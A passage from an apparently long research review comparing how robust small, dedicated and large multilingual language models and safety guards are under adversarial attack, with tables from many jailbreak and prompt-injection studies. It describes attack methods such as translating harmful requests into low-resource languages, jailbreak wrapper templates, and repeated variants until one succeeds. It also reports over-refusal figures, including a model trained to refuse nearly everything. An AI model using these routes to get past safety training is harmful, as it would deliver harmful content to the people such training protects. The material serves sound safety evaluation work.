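MuRIL was clearly the hardest to fool. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise that training a model specifically for Bangla did not make it robust. This is a fair reading, but the table doesn't show that training on several languages did either. IndicBERTv2 is a regional model like MuRIL, and BAE fooled it almost as often as it fooled BanglaBERT. The two regional models differ by more than twice as much as XLM-R and BanglaBERT do.

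Ahmed and colleagues suggest that MuRIL's broader vocabulary protects it by making it less dependent on particular tokens. They didn't test this, and IndicBERTv2's results give some reason to doubt it. Lent reports that IndicBERTv2 has 278 million parameters. If its body is the standard size, about 85 million parameters, the rest would be enough for a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens. That would be as large as XLM-R's, yet IndicBERTv2 was easier to fool than XLM-R under all three attacks in the table. A large vocabulary could still help if more of it consists of Bangla words, which researchers could check by counting the tokens that Bangla text uses.

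The dedicated models also use a design called ELECTRA, in which a model learns to spot words that another program has replaced, while most of the others learned to fill in hidden words. This difference in training could affect how the models respond to attacks that replace words, regardless of how many languages they cover.

The experiments used a single random seed, so it is unknown how much the figures would vary between training runs. Each figure is an average over four datasets and three ways of choosing the attacked training examples, which makes MuRIL's 10-point lead over XLM-R less likely to be due to chance. Only software checked whether the altered comments kept their meaning, and it can be too lenient with very short texts. The team had also not finished testing the models without adversarial training, so MuRIL may have been more robust from the start, or it may have learned more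 from the attacked examples.

### A small Polish model ahead of much larger ones

The clearest case of a small dedicated model beating larger ones comes from Poland. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) built classifiers that decide whether a request to a chat assistant, or its reply, is safe. They labelled over 7,000 Polish texts by hand, kept 900 for testing and trained several models on the rest.

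The small model is HerBERT, a Polish encoder with the same general design as BERT. Its competitors include Llama Guard 3, a shared safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, and PLLuM, a model of the same size adapted to Polish. The team fine-tuned all three, in some cases adding examples machine-translated from English. They used PolyGuard-Qwen, a safety classifier for 17 languages, without fine-tuning.

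In the robustness test, each text was given between 1 and 20 random changes, such as typing errors, missing accents and scanning errors. The scores are F1 averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, where 1 is perfect. A classifier that always answered "unsafe" would score about 0.44.

| Model | Training examples | Ordinary text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT | Hand-labelled Polish | 0.927 | 0.913 |
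| HerBERT | All, including translations | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | All, including translations | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| PLLuM, 8 billion | All, including translations | 0.929 | 0.748 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | None added | 0.924 | 0.882 |

The models perform almost equally well on ordinary text, so a gap in basic ability doesn't explain their differences on altered text. The HerBERT model trained only on hand-labelled Polish lost 1.4 points out of 100 on altered text, while Llama Guard lost 12.4 and PLLuM 18.1. A larger or more widely shared model is therefore not always harder to fool.

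HerBERT's lead over PolyGuard-Qwen is less certain because it depends on choosing the training set that happened to work best on altered text. A team with only the scores on ordinary text would have picked the version of HerBERT trained on all the examples, which scored 0.879 on altered text, no better than PolyGuard-Qwen.

HerBERT's specialisation in Polish may not explain its success either, since PLLuM is also specialised for Polish and its performance fell the most under attack. HerBERT is an encoder with a classification head, while the 8-billion-parameter models are decoders that generate the label as text. This difference could matter as much as language or size.

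The changes are also random, so they resemble careless typing more than the work of an attacker who keeps trying until something works. The team used the same altered texts for every model. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested the classifiers on Polish translations of replies to requests that people or programs had disguised to get past safety training. Llama Guard scored slightly higher than HerBERT on these, at 0.774 against 0.754, so HerBERT's advantage seems to be specific to damaged spelling.

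A filter at the grants office would still benefit from resistance to damaged spelling, because applicants make typing errors and fraudsters can misspell words deliberately. The office could copy the method by collecting a few thousand hand-labelled messages and fine-tuning an encoder in its own language. Matching HerBERT would be harder, because Polish is a medium-resourced language with far more text than most, and the Goldfish results suggest that a dedicated model trained on only 5 or 10 MB would perform far worse.

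## Testing chat models in many languages

Few languages have their own chat model, so an office that wants an assistant usually has to use a multilingual one. Its developers probably used mainly English examples to train it to refuse harmful requests, so the office needs to know whether the model also refuses them in the office's language.

### Why refusals may not carry over

A shared model may know a language well without having seen a refusal in it. Refusals learned in English carry over only if the model treats a request much as it would treat the same request in English. The result depends on two things:

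harmful answers = u × (1 − r),

where u is the share of harmful requests that the model can understand and carry out, and r is the share of those that it refuses. Three invented cases show how they interact:

- English: u = 100%, r = 99%, so 1% harmful answers
- a language the model knows fairly well: u = 80%, r = 60%, so 32%
- a language it barely knows: u = 10%, r = 20%, so 8%

The middle case is the most dangerous, so a model can become less safe as it gets better at a small language.

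Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, give reasons to expect a low r. Of the 207 safety studies they reviewed, 189 dealt only or mainly with English. They also report that in languages with little text, reward models, which score replies during safety training, pick the better of two replies only 49–50% of the time. This is no better than chance, so the scores can't teach a model which replies to avoid. They conclude that safety training added after pretraining is bound to be ineffective in these languages. Later experiments give some reason to doubt this conclusion.

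In 2023, attackers who could try several low-resource languages got harmful answers from GPT-4 nearly 80% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. Simply translating a harmful request now works much less often on the best models. In tests published in 2025, GPT-4o answered at most 8% of plain harmful requests in any of ten languages. By October 2026, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters answered 1.2% of harmful requests in Zulu, one of the languages that had worked well against GPT-4. These tests used different requests and judges, so only the general direction of their results can be compared.

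The gap persists in some models. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, sorted 18 languages into four tiers by available resources and found that safety dropped sharply between the second and third tiers in every model they tested.

### Two attacks in ten languages

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six chat models on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench (Mazeika et al.). The models received each request in plain wording, in formal logic notation, and inside an elaborate template that earlier researchers had tuned against GPT-4o. The table averages the results over four high-resource languages (English, Spanish, German and Chinese) and three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu).

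| Model | Plain: high | Plain: low | Logic: high | Logic: low | Template: high | Template: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 14% | 36% | 70% | 27% | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 4% | 30% | 54% | 39% | 97% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11% | 50% | 65% | 38% | 93% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11% | 40% | 60% | 43% | 43% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 6% | 56% | 60% | 21% | 53% |
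| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 3% | 8% | 15% | 23% | 26% |

Atil and colleagues conclude that models are safer in high-resource languages when people ask plainly, but more vulnerable to these attacks. They suggest that models follow a disguised request better in a language they know well. The averages support their conclusion for the three smallest models. But the template worked better in the low-resource languages on the larger Llama model and GPT-4o, perhaps because these models understand Bengali and Swahili well enough to follow it.

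The effect of model size on safety was mixed. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters cut the template's success rate from 93% to 43% in high-resource languages but raised it from 71% to 85% in low-resource ones. On plain requests, the larger model did somewhat better in the low-resource languages and no better in the others. Across all languages and methods, Atil and colleagues found the larger Llama model safer (p = 0.04) but no significant difference between the two Qwen models (p = 0.31). The template is a single prompt, so another might work better in different languages. The researchers also left nonsensical replies out of the harmful count, which lowers the figures for small models in languages they handle poorly.

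Defences also worked unevenly. A prompt that makes the model check its own reply cut the template's success against GPT-4o by 70% to 100%, depending on the language. With the smaller Qwen model, the same prompt raised harmful answers to plain English requests from 11.5% to about 27.5%.

The other defence was a small multilingual filter that screens replies. Atil and colleagues trained it only on the smaller Qwen model's replies to plain requests. The best version still caught 99% of the bad replies produced by the logic attack, and 78% of the replies it flagged were bad. On other models' replies to plain requests, only 55% of flagged replies were bad. Bad replies are much rarer there, so false alarms make up a larger share of flagged replies even if the filter is equally good at telling good replies from bad ones.

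### Low attack success without refusals

A team can give a mainly English model a new language cheaply by fine-tuning it on translated example conversations. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, show why such a model can look safer than it is. They tested two, PALO and Parrot, which handle both images and text. PALO answered only 6% of harmful text requests in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, compared with 24% to 33% in high-resource languages. But it rarely refused in those two languages, and instead described images that weren't there, repeated itself or changed the subject. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure".

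Qwen3-VL, whose developers used multilingual data at every stage of training, showed the opposite pattern. It gave harmful answers to 3% of the English requests and 16% of the Bengali ones. Malik and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands Bengali and that the gap comes from a lack of safety training.

The paper describes Qwen3-VL's safety as genuine, which seems too generous. When the harmful request was inside an image, the model refused at most 21% of the time and gave a harmful answer at most 16% of the time, so at least 63% of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Qwen3-VL also has a newer and stronger base model than the other two models, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the timing of the multilingual training.

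### Harmful requests and harmless twins in 60 languages

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built a much larger test, MSafeTemp, which also measures over-refusal. One obstacle was that well-behaved models often refuse to translate harmful requests. They got around it by removing the harmful part first:

1. A language model replaces the few words that make a request harmful with labelled blanks.
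2. It translates the remaining template, which is harmless by itself, and two paraphrases of it.
3. It fills the blanks directly in the target language, up to five times per template.
4. It fills them again with harmless words, to make a matching request that a good assistant should answer.
5. Where possible, it makes a local version that names real groups, institutions or events from the culture concerned.

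One template, "Write a message persuading pensioners to [action]", becomes harmful when filled in with "send us their bank PIN" and harmless with "renew their library cards". A second model from a different family checks the results at each stage.

Neuwinger and colleagues expanded the 200 HarmBench requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, which they used only for testing. They expanded another 2,500 requests from the WildGuardMix collection, nearly all of them already disguised in some way, into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They kept everything derived from 500 of these requests for testing and used the rest for training.

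Safety specialists then made 600 assessments of 440 prompts in 11 languages. They rated the wording 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some refusals counted as over-refusal may therefore be reasonable. Ten of the 11 languages were European and the other was Chinese, so nobody checked the prompts in languages such as Hausa or Yoruba.

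### Eight shared models

The table gives results for the HarmBench requests. For the last two columns, the researchers put the local versions and the harmless prompts inside published jailbreak templates, or *wrappers*. Apertus is a fully open family of models from Switzerland, and all three researchers also worked on its later version, Apertus 1.5.

| Model | Parameters | Harmful answers: original English | Harmful answers: translated | Over-refusal | Harmful answers: wrapped | Over-refusal: wrapped |
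|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% | <0.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 13.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% | 16.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 10.3% | 26.6% |
| Apertus | 8 billion | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 31.8% | 5.3% |
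| Apertus | 70 billion | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% | 30.9% | 6.0% |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 billion | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% | 24.6% | 8.7% |

An English test would be a poor guide to these models. Olmo answered none of the original English requests but 13.7% of the translated ones, including 25% of those in Bengali. Llama did worse in English than in the average translation, partly because of the rewriting, since Llama's rate was 8.0% on English prompts built from the same templates. But it did worse in a few languages than in English, answering 16% of requests in Yoruba.

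The two original Apertus models offer the closest test of size alone, because they share a training recipe. The larger one has nearly nine times as many parameters but was no harder to attack with translated requests or wrappers. It did better on the local versions without wrappers, answering 6.0% of them compared with the smaller model's 12.2%, and it refused about half as many harmless requests. The extra parameters seem to have made it more useful without making it consistently safer. The comparison with wrappers is less certain, because the length limit cut off about 40% of the larger model's answers before the judge scored them.

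Apertus 1.5 has the same number of parameters as the smaller original Apertus model. Translated harmful requests succeed against it only 1.9% of the time, but wrappers still work 24.6% of the time, and it refuses a quarter of the harmless requests. Its results also differ greatly between languages, which the average does not show.

| Language | Harmful requests answered by Apertus 1.5 | Harmless requests refused |
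|---|---|---|
| German | 0.1% | 36.0% |
| Polish | 0.9% | 25.9% |
| Swahili | 8.4% | 14.1% |
| Zulu | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| Hausa | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Yoruba | 15.5% | 3.1% |

In German, the model refuses far too readily. In Zulu, Hausa and Yoruba, it hardly ever refuses a harmless request and answers many more harmful ones, as expected if refusals carried over only in part. For the local versions, the rate in Hausa was 38.6%, compared with an average of 1.9%, so the average would be almost useless to an office working in one of these languages.

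A persistent attacker can still succeed against Qwen3.5, despite its low rates. Each original request has about 870 translated variants, and at least one variant worked for 42% of the requests that the model refused in their original form. If each variant had an independent 0.4% chance of working, that figure would be about 97% (1 − 0.996^870 ≈ 0.97). The model's failures are concentrated on certain requests, so it resists the others more reliably than independent chances would suggest. For Olmo, Llama and the larger Apertus model, at least one variant worked for every request they had originally refused.

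### Smaller and larger models in the same family

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested smaller models with wrappers, which makes it possible to compare two sizes in four families.

| Family | Parameters | Harmful answers: wrapped | Over-refusal: wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 8 → 70 billion | 31.8% → 30.9% | 5.3% → 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 → 27 billion | 0.8% → <0.1% | 34.1% → 31.1% |
| Olmo 3 → 3.1 | 7 → 32 billion | 22.3% → 16.6% | 10.0% → 16.8% |
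| Llama 3.1 → 3.3 | 8 → 70 billion | 24.6% → 10.3% | 8.2% → 26.6% |

The larger model gave fewer harmful answers in every family, though in Apertus the difference was under one point. In Olmo and Llama, the larger model also refused more harmless requests, so at least some of its advantage may come from refusing more of everything. The models in each of these two pairs are also different versions, so their developers may have changed the safety training as well as the size.

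Differences between model families are much larger. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers about one fortieth as often as the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. In a separate test on 200 requests, at least one of ten wrappers worked for 65% of requests on the smaller Apertus model and 4% on the small Qwen model. Neuwinger and colleagues say the results suggest that safety training matters more than size. These comparisons support that view, although Qwen also refuses many harmless requests.

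### Training refusals in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues then used their training prompts to train several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, they fine-tuned each model on refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, mixed with a larger amount of general instruction data. In the second, they sampled the model's own replies and used DPO to make it favour the better ones. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs of replies concerned harmless requests, so this stage mainly taught the model to stop refusing them.

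| Apertus, 8 billion | Before | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Over-refusal, HarmBench | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Harmful answers, wrapped | 31.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Over-refusal, wrapped | 5.3% | 20.5% | 8.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3% | 50.3% | 51.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.6% | 60.1% | 61.7% |

The training reduced harmful answers far more than increasing model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters did. Its main drawback was worse performance in mathematics. Neuwinger and colleagues think this may come from the quality of the general instruction data, in which case a better data mixture could avoid it. A grants office might accept weaker mathematics in an assistant that explains application rules, but probably not in one that calculates payments.

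The training increased over-refusal more in other models. In Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, it reduced harmful answers from 21.5% to 2.9% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.7% to 19.8%.

Sixteen of the test languages, including Hausa, Zulu and Welsh, did not appear in the safety training. The rate of harmful answers fell in these languages too, ending at most 1.2 percentage points above the rate in the training languages. Teams working in small languages may therefore not need refusals written in those languages. The result also counts against Lucas and colleagues' conclusion that safety training after pretraining is bound to fail. Their argument may still hold for languages that the starting model barely understands, where safety training has little to build on.

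The results have several limits:

- **Shared methods:** the training and test prompts come from different original requests but the same procedure, so the model may have partly learned to recognise the procedure's style.
- **Single messages:** none of the prompts is a conversation. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training hardly protected small models against an attacker who steers a conversation step by step.
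- **Model judges:** a language model scored the replies. Two other judges agreed with it only moderately on 2,500 replies to harmful requests, with scores of 0.40 and 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both still found fewer harmful answers after the full training.

### Dedicated and regional chat models

Direct comparisons between dedicated and shared chat models under attack seem to be rare. The most useful evidence on a dedicated family comes from PLLuM, the Polish models that one team used as a starting point for its classifiers. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of Polish research institutions built the models with 140 billion tokens of Polish text, 77,000 example instructions and 100,000 comparisons between replies. That is about 700 times as much text as Goldfish has for its best-supplied languages.

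In the developers' own safety tests, the attack success rate depended almost entirely on the last stage of training.

| Version | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct (trained on example instructions) | 78.6% | 70.7% |
| Chat (also trained on preferences) | 0.76% | 0.79% |

The larger model did slightly better before the preference training and no better after it. Specialising in Polish evidently didn't protect the instruct versions. The chat versions show that a model built for one language can learn to refuse reliably in that language, at least on the tests its developers chose. They also refused 5–10% of harmless requests, while the other models in the comparison refused less than 1%.

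Neuwinger and colleagues report one result for regional models. EuroLLM, a 22-billion-parameter model for mainly European languages, gave harmful answers to 22.1% of the wrapped requests and refused 11.6% of the wrapped harmless ones. Among shared models of roughly similar size, Olmo had a somewhat lower attack success rate at 16.6%, while Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS were below 1% but refused far more harmless requests. About a third of the languages in the test are not European, which probably puts EuroLLM at a disadvantage.

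Neither result shows whether limiting a chat model to fewer languages makes it safer. A fairer test would apply the same preference training in Polish to PLLuM and the shared models it started from, then attack them all with the same Polish prompts.

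## Raising robustness without a larger model

Lent's claim is about the number of parameters, so each measure that makes a small model safer without adding parameters weakens it. Adversarial training made small classifiers safer, and multilingual safety training did the same for chat models with 8 billion parameters. The grants office can also put a second small model in front of the first, give the first model more computation before it answers, transfer hardening from another language, or reserve some parameters for its own language.

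### A separate safety classifier

A *guard* is a classifier that checks the user's request, the assistant's reply or both, and blocks text it flags as unsafe. An attacker must get past both the guard and the assistant. If an assistant answers 30% of attacks and a guard misses 20% of harmful texts (both invented figures), 6% of attacks (0.30 × 0.20) get through, provided the two models fail independently. They may not fail independently, because the same disguise can work on both.

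Developers release guards in several sizes, so we can compare them to see where size helps. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guards with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters that support 119 languages. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained guards with 0.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters on 1.9 million examples in 17 languages. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Guard | Test | Smallest guard | 7 or 8 billion parameters |
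|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Toxic prompts, English | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | Toxic prompts, 30 less common languages | 72.2 | 83.9 |
| PolyGuard | Toxic prompts, English | 92.3 | 91.3 |
| PolyGuard | Toxic prompts, other languages | 71.6 | 83.2 |
| PolyGuard | Harmful requests, English | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| PolyGuard | Harmful requests, other languages | 73.6 | 86.4 |

A guard more than ten times as large is hardly any better in English but gains about 12 points in other languages. An office that picked a small shared guard because of its English scores would therefore be making a mistake. The pattern is weaker when Qwen3Guard classifies replies, where the largest guard gains 3 to 4 points in both English and other languages.

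The guard's settings can matter even more. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the user can treat as unsafe or safe. In the 30 less common languages, the largest guard scores 83.9 when "controversial" is treated as unsafe and 43.9 when it is treated as safe.

Training for a region can make up for much of the difference in model size. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) trained guards for eight Southeast Asian languages on about 870,000 machine-generated examples per language. On everyday requests with local content in the regional languages, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 98.8 out of 100, compared with 99.0 for the 12-billion-parameter version and 82.6 for the smallest PolyGuard model. SEA-Guard's lead developer had also helped write the test, so the test may favour SEA-Guard.

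They did not train any model smaller than 4 billion parameters because they consider guards of about 0.5 billion unreliable. They base this on the small PolyGuard model, which was trained on only two of the eight languages, so it provides little evidence about a small guard made for one language.

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) presents two such guards for Polish, built using 6,885 texts rated by more than 1,500 volunteers. The paper compares them with other guards on 3,000 randomly chosen messages from Polish users to chat models. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

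| Guard | Parameters | Messages flagged | Rightly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard, smaller | 124 million | 85 | 66 | 19 |
| Bielik Guard, larger | 443 million | 89 | 67 | 22 |
| HerBERT | 124 million | 206 | 65 | 141 |
| Qwen3Guard | 600 million | 581 | 66 | 515 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 537 | 42 | 495 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 323 | 44 | 279 |

HerBERT, a Polish classifier, did very well on damaged spelling in the tests by Krasnodębska and colleagues. Here two thirds of its alarms were false, partly because harmful messages are rare in real traffic.

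Each guard used its own definition of "unsafe", and people checked its alarms against that definition, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Nobody labelled the messages that no guard had flagged, so the number of harmful messages each guard missed is unknown. Another test gives some idea of how much the guards miss. On 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, the smaller Bielik Guard caught only 55.7% and the larger one 71.4%. An earlier version of the smaller guard had caught 70.2%, but with almost twice as many false alarms on the real messages. The developers accepted more missed crime prompts in exchange for fewer false alarms, and their crime category includes fraud.

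Size also helped on damaged text. When Wróbel and colleagues changed accents, capitals, letters and spacing, the smaller guard's F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.638 and the larger one's from 0.791 to 0.694. If the larger model has the usual width of 1,024, its body is about 3.6 times as big as the smaller one's, the same ratio as between the two sizes of XLM-R. It also has a larger vocabulary, so the bigger body may not explain all of its advantage. Wróbel and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches for weaknesses. Tasawong and colleagues, who inserted extra spaces into harmful texts, also found their larger guards the steadiest.

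Training a guard on disguised requests prepares it for them and takes fewer resources than using a larger guard. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 such examples in English and translated them into eight languages. Adding them to the training data raised an 8-billion-parameter guard's F1 score on disguised requests from 88.5 to 91.5. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored 69.6. The test requests came from the same procedure as the training examples, so the gain on an unfamiliar disguise is probably smaller. A smaller guard also outscored a larger one in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), where a 0.6-billion-parameter guard averaged 83.6 across languages, compared with 75.2 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3.

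Developers can also use a guard to train the assistant, which then needs no extra parameters when it answers. Qwen3Guard's developers rewarded a chat model with 4 billion parameters whenever the guard judged its reply safe. The share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, which made the model useless. A second reward, which also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals, produced fewer safe replies (86.5%) but lowered the refusal rate to 5.3%.

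### More computation for each answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. In the extra steps, a model can recall a rule, such as "ignore any instructions inside the applicant's letter", and apply it.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning makes models more robust, using o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. In one task, the models had to do arithmetic and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. With the attacker's effort held constant, the attacks' success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In some tests it rose at first, because models that reasoned very little weren't capable enough for the attack to work.

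Longer reasoning did not reliably help with harmful requests. The attacker reworded them until the harmful purpose was no longer visible, and it was then unclear whether an answer broke any rule. However, forty human testers needed more attempts per success when the model reasoned longer, averaging 11.0 at the lowest level of reasoning, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average is based on only 20 successes.

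Smaller open models show the same split. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They cut the reasoning off at a set length or added the word "Wait" to prolong it. The 32-billion-parameter QwQ ignored about 35% of planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused about 70% of harmful requests at every length.

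The gain also depends on hiding the reasoning. If an attacker can read it, every further token is another chance for something harmful or secret to appear. With a risk of at least p per token, the chance of at least one slip in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p were a hypothetical 1 in 10,000, the probability would be 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. When Wu and colleagues checked one 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning for signs of the planted instructions, the share with no such signs fell from about 90% to below 20%.

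Extra computation seems to help most in models that already have some resistance to attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* compared three vision-language models, one with no adversarial training, one with some and one with extensive training. Telling the models to ignore text planted in the image made the extensively trained one much harder to attack, helped the one with some training only a little and made the one with none slightly easier to attack. Model size did not explain the results. A team therefore can't count on longer reasoning to replace adversarial training.

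Having a small model reason for longer saves the team memory but not computation. By the approximation used earlier, a model with 1 billion parameters that writes 16,000 tokens does as much arithmetic as one with 32 billion that writes 500. Longer reasoning also doesn't help the office's sorting program, because an ordinary classifier produces its label in a single pass, with no reasoning to extend. It may be worthwhile for an assistant, but Wu and colleagues tested no model with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Zaremba and colleagues found that some attacks work by making the model reason less, so an operator can watch for unusually short reasoning as a warning sign.

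### Hardening borrowed from another language

If a model handles several languages with the same parameters, making it more robust in one may also make it more robust in the others. Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023), in *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?*, tested this on models that translate into English. They altered about 10% of the words in only the French training sentences, then tested every language on altered text.

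The table shows how many BLEU points (overlap with a reference translation, out of 100) the ordinary model lost on altered text, and how many the model hardened in French recovered. German, Spanish and Italian shared one model with French, while Japanese, Arabic and Chinese shared another.

| Language | Letters altered: lost | Won back | Words altered: lost | Won back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 12.7 | 2.4 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
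| Spanish | 14.5 | 3.5 | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| Italian | 13.4 | 3.3 | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| Japanese | 2.0 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 9.1 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Chinese | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 2.6 |

The French score recovered 13.7 of the 17.7 points it had lost to altered letters in the first model. The related languages recovered between a seventh and a quarter of their losses, although the training data contained no altered sentences in those languages. Their scores on clean text hardly changed. Pan and colleagues conclude that resistance to altered letters transfers more easily between related languages, and resistance to altered words between distant ones. The second claim fits the table, but the first is doubtful because Arabic recovered a larger share of what it lost to altered letters than any of the three related languages did.

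The alterations were random, so the results are weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who adapts. *AnchorRep* (2026) is closer to the office's problem. It tests a defence for chat models that uses a direction in the model's internal vectors associated with refusing, calculated from English text alone. On 100 harmful requests per language, harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 5 to 0 in English, 12 to 2 in Spanish and 5 to 2 in Chinese. A Llama model that started with 1 to 5 harmful answers per language didn't improve. Only the drop in Spanish is clearly larger than chance, and Spanish is a major language, so this is little evidence that the defence works in small ones.

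Guards seem to need examples in only a few languages. Joshi and colleagues trained guards on 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 languages and tested each on 17. The average F1 score for requests rose from 79.1 with two languages to 84.3 with four, but only to 85.3 with twelve. These averages include the training languages, but if a language gained much from its own examples, adding eight more languages should have raised the average by more than one point. The safety training by Neuwinger and colleagues also carried over to languages it had left out.

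The same sharing helps attackers. Malik and colleagues altered images to disrupt a model's captions in one language and found that the captions in other languages got worse too. Attacks made in Bengali even carried over to English and French. An attacker could therefore develop an attack in a language with good tools and use it in a language without them.

A small model dedicated to one language can't gain robustness from adversarial training in another, because it shares no parameters across languages. Its developers can only translate adversarial examples and train on those. The transfer of robustness between languages is therefore a reason to share a model across languages, though it weakens the argument for making the model larger.

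### Parameters reserved for each language

A developer can also add capacity that only one language uses. X-MOD, a multilingual encoder from 2022, has a small module for each language in every layer, and all languages share the rest of the model. A message passes through the shared parts and only its own language's modules.

For example, suppose a model has 12 layers with a width of 768, and each module shrinks a vector to half its width and expands it again. One language then needs

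12 × 2 × 768 × 384 ≈ 7.1 million parameters.

Nine languages need 64 million parameters, but each message uses only 7.1 million of them, about 8% of the standard body. In the developers' tests on ordinary text, quality held up much better than in a fully shared model as they added languages. A more drastic approach is to train a separate copy of a shared model, called a *language expert*, for each language or group of languages. This takes far more storage, though each message still passes through only one or a few experts.

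These designs target the curse of multilinguality, and they might also reduce the interference between languages that an attacker could exploit. The tests on ordinary text can't show whether they do. The designs also add a weak point, because something has to decide which module or expert each message goes to. If an applicant mixes English into a message in the local language, it might go to the wrong one. A sudden drop in accuracy on mixed-language messages would suggest that this is happening.

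Language-specific modules could make it easier to transfer robustness from one language to another. A team could train the model's shared parameters on adversarial examples in a high-resource language, then switch in the module for its own language. The team would have to test whether the robustness remains after the switch.

### The grants office's choice

Suppose the office's language has 100 MB of text, and staff have labelled 3,000 messages and set 1,000 of them aside for testing. These figures, and all the results below, are invented to illustrate the decision. The candidates for the sorting program are:

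- the dedicated Goldfish model with 125 million parameters
- XLM-R base, which has a body of the same size
- XLM-R large, with its bigger body
- a regional model, if one covers the language

The office fine-tunes each candidate twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a few rounds of adversarial training on replaced words. This need not be expensive, as Ahmed and colleagues ran all their attacks and adversarial training for Bangla on a single consumer graphics card. Every version then goes through the same tests, with three random seeds:

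1. Measure clean accuracy and count the honest messages wrongly flagged as fraud.
2. Attack with replaced words, allowing the same number of queries against each version, and have speakers check that the original labels still fit.
3. Attack in ways the training did not include, such as misspellings and an added English sentence.
4. Recalculate the success rates on the messages that every version got right before the attack.

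The third test should count the most, because applicants will not use only the attack the office trained on. The table gives possible results for this test, including two alternatives for the hardened XLM-R large.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, ordinary | 84% | 55% | 38% |
| Goldfish, hardened | 84% | 30% | 59% |
| XLM-R large, ordinary | 86% | 40% | 52% |
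| XLM-R large, hardened (outcome A) | 86% | 22% | 67% |
| XLM-R large, hardened (outcome B) | 86% | 30% | 60% |

Only a comparison between the hardened Goldfish and the hardened XLM-R large is fair. Comparing the two ordinary versions would exaggerate the need for the larger model, and hardening only Goldfish would understate it. With 1,000 messages, the margin of error on the difference between the hardened versions is at most about 4.4 points, so the office might decide beforehand to require a lead of at least 5.

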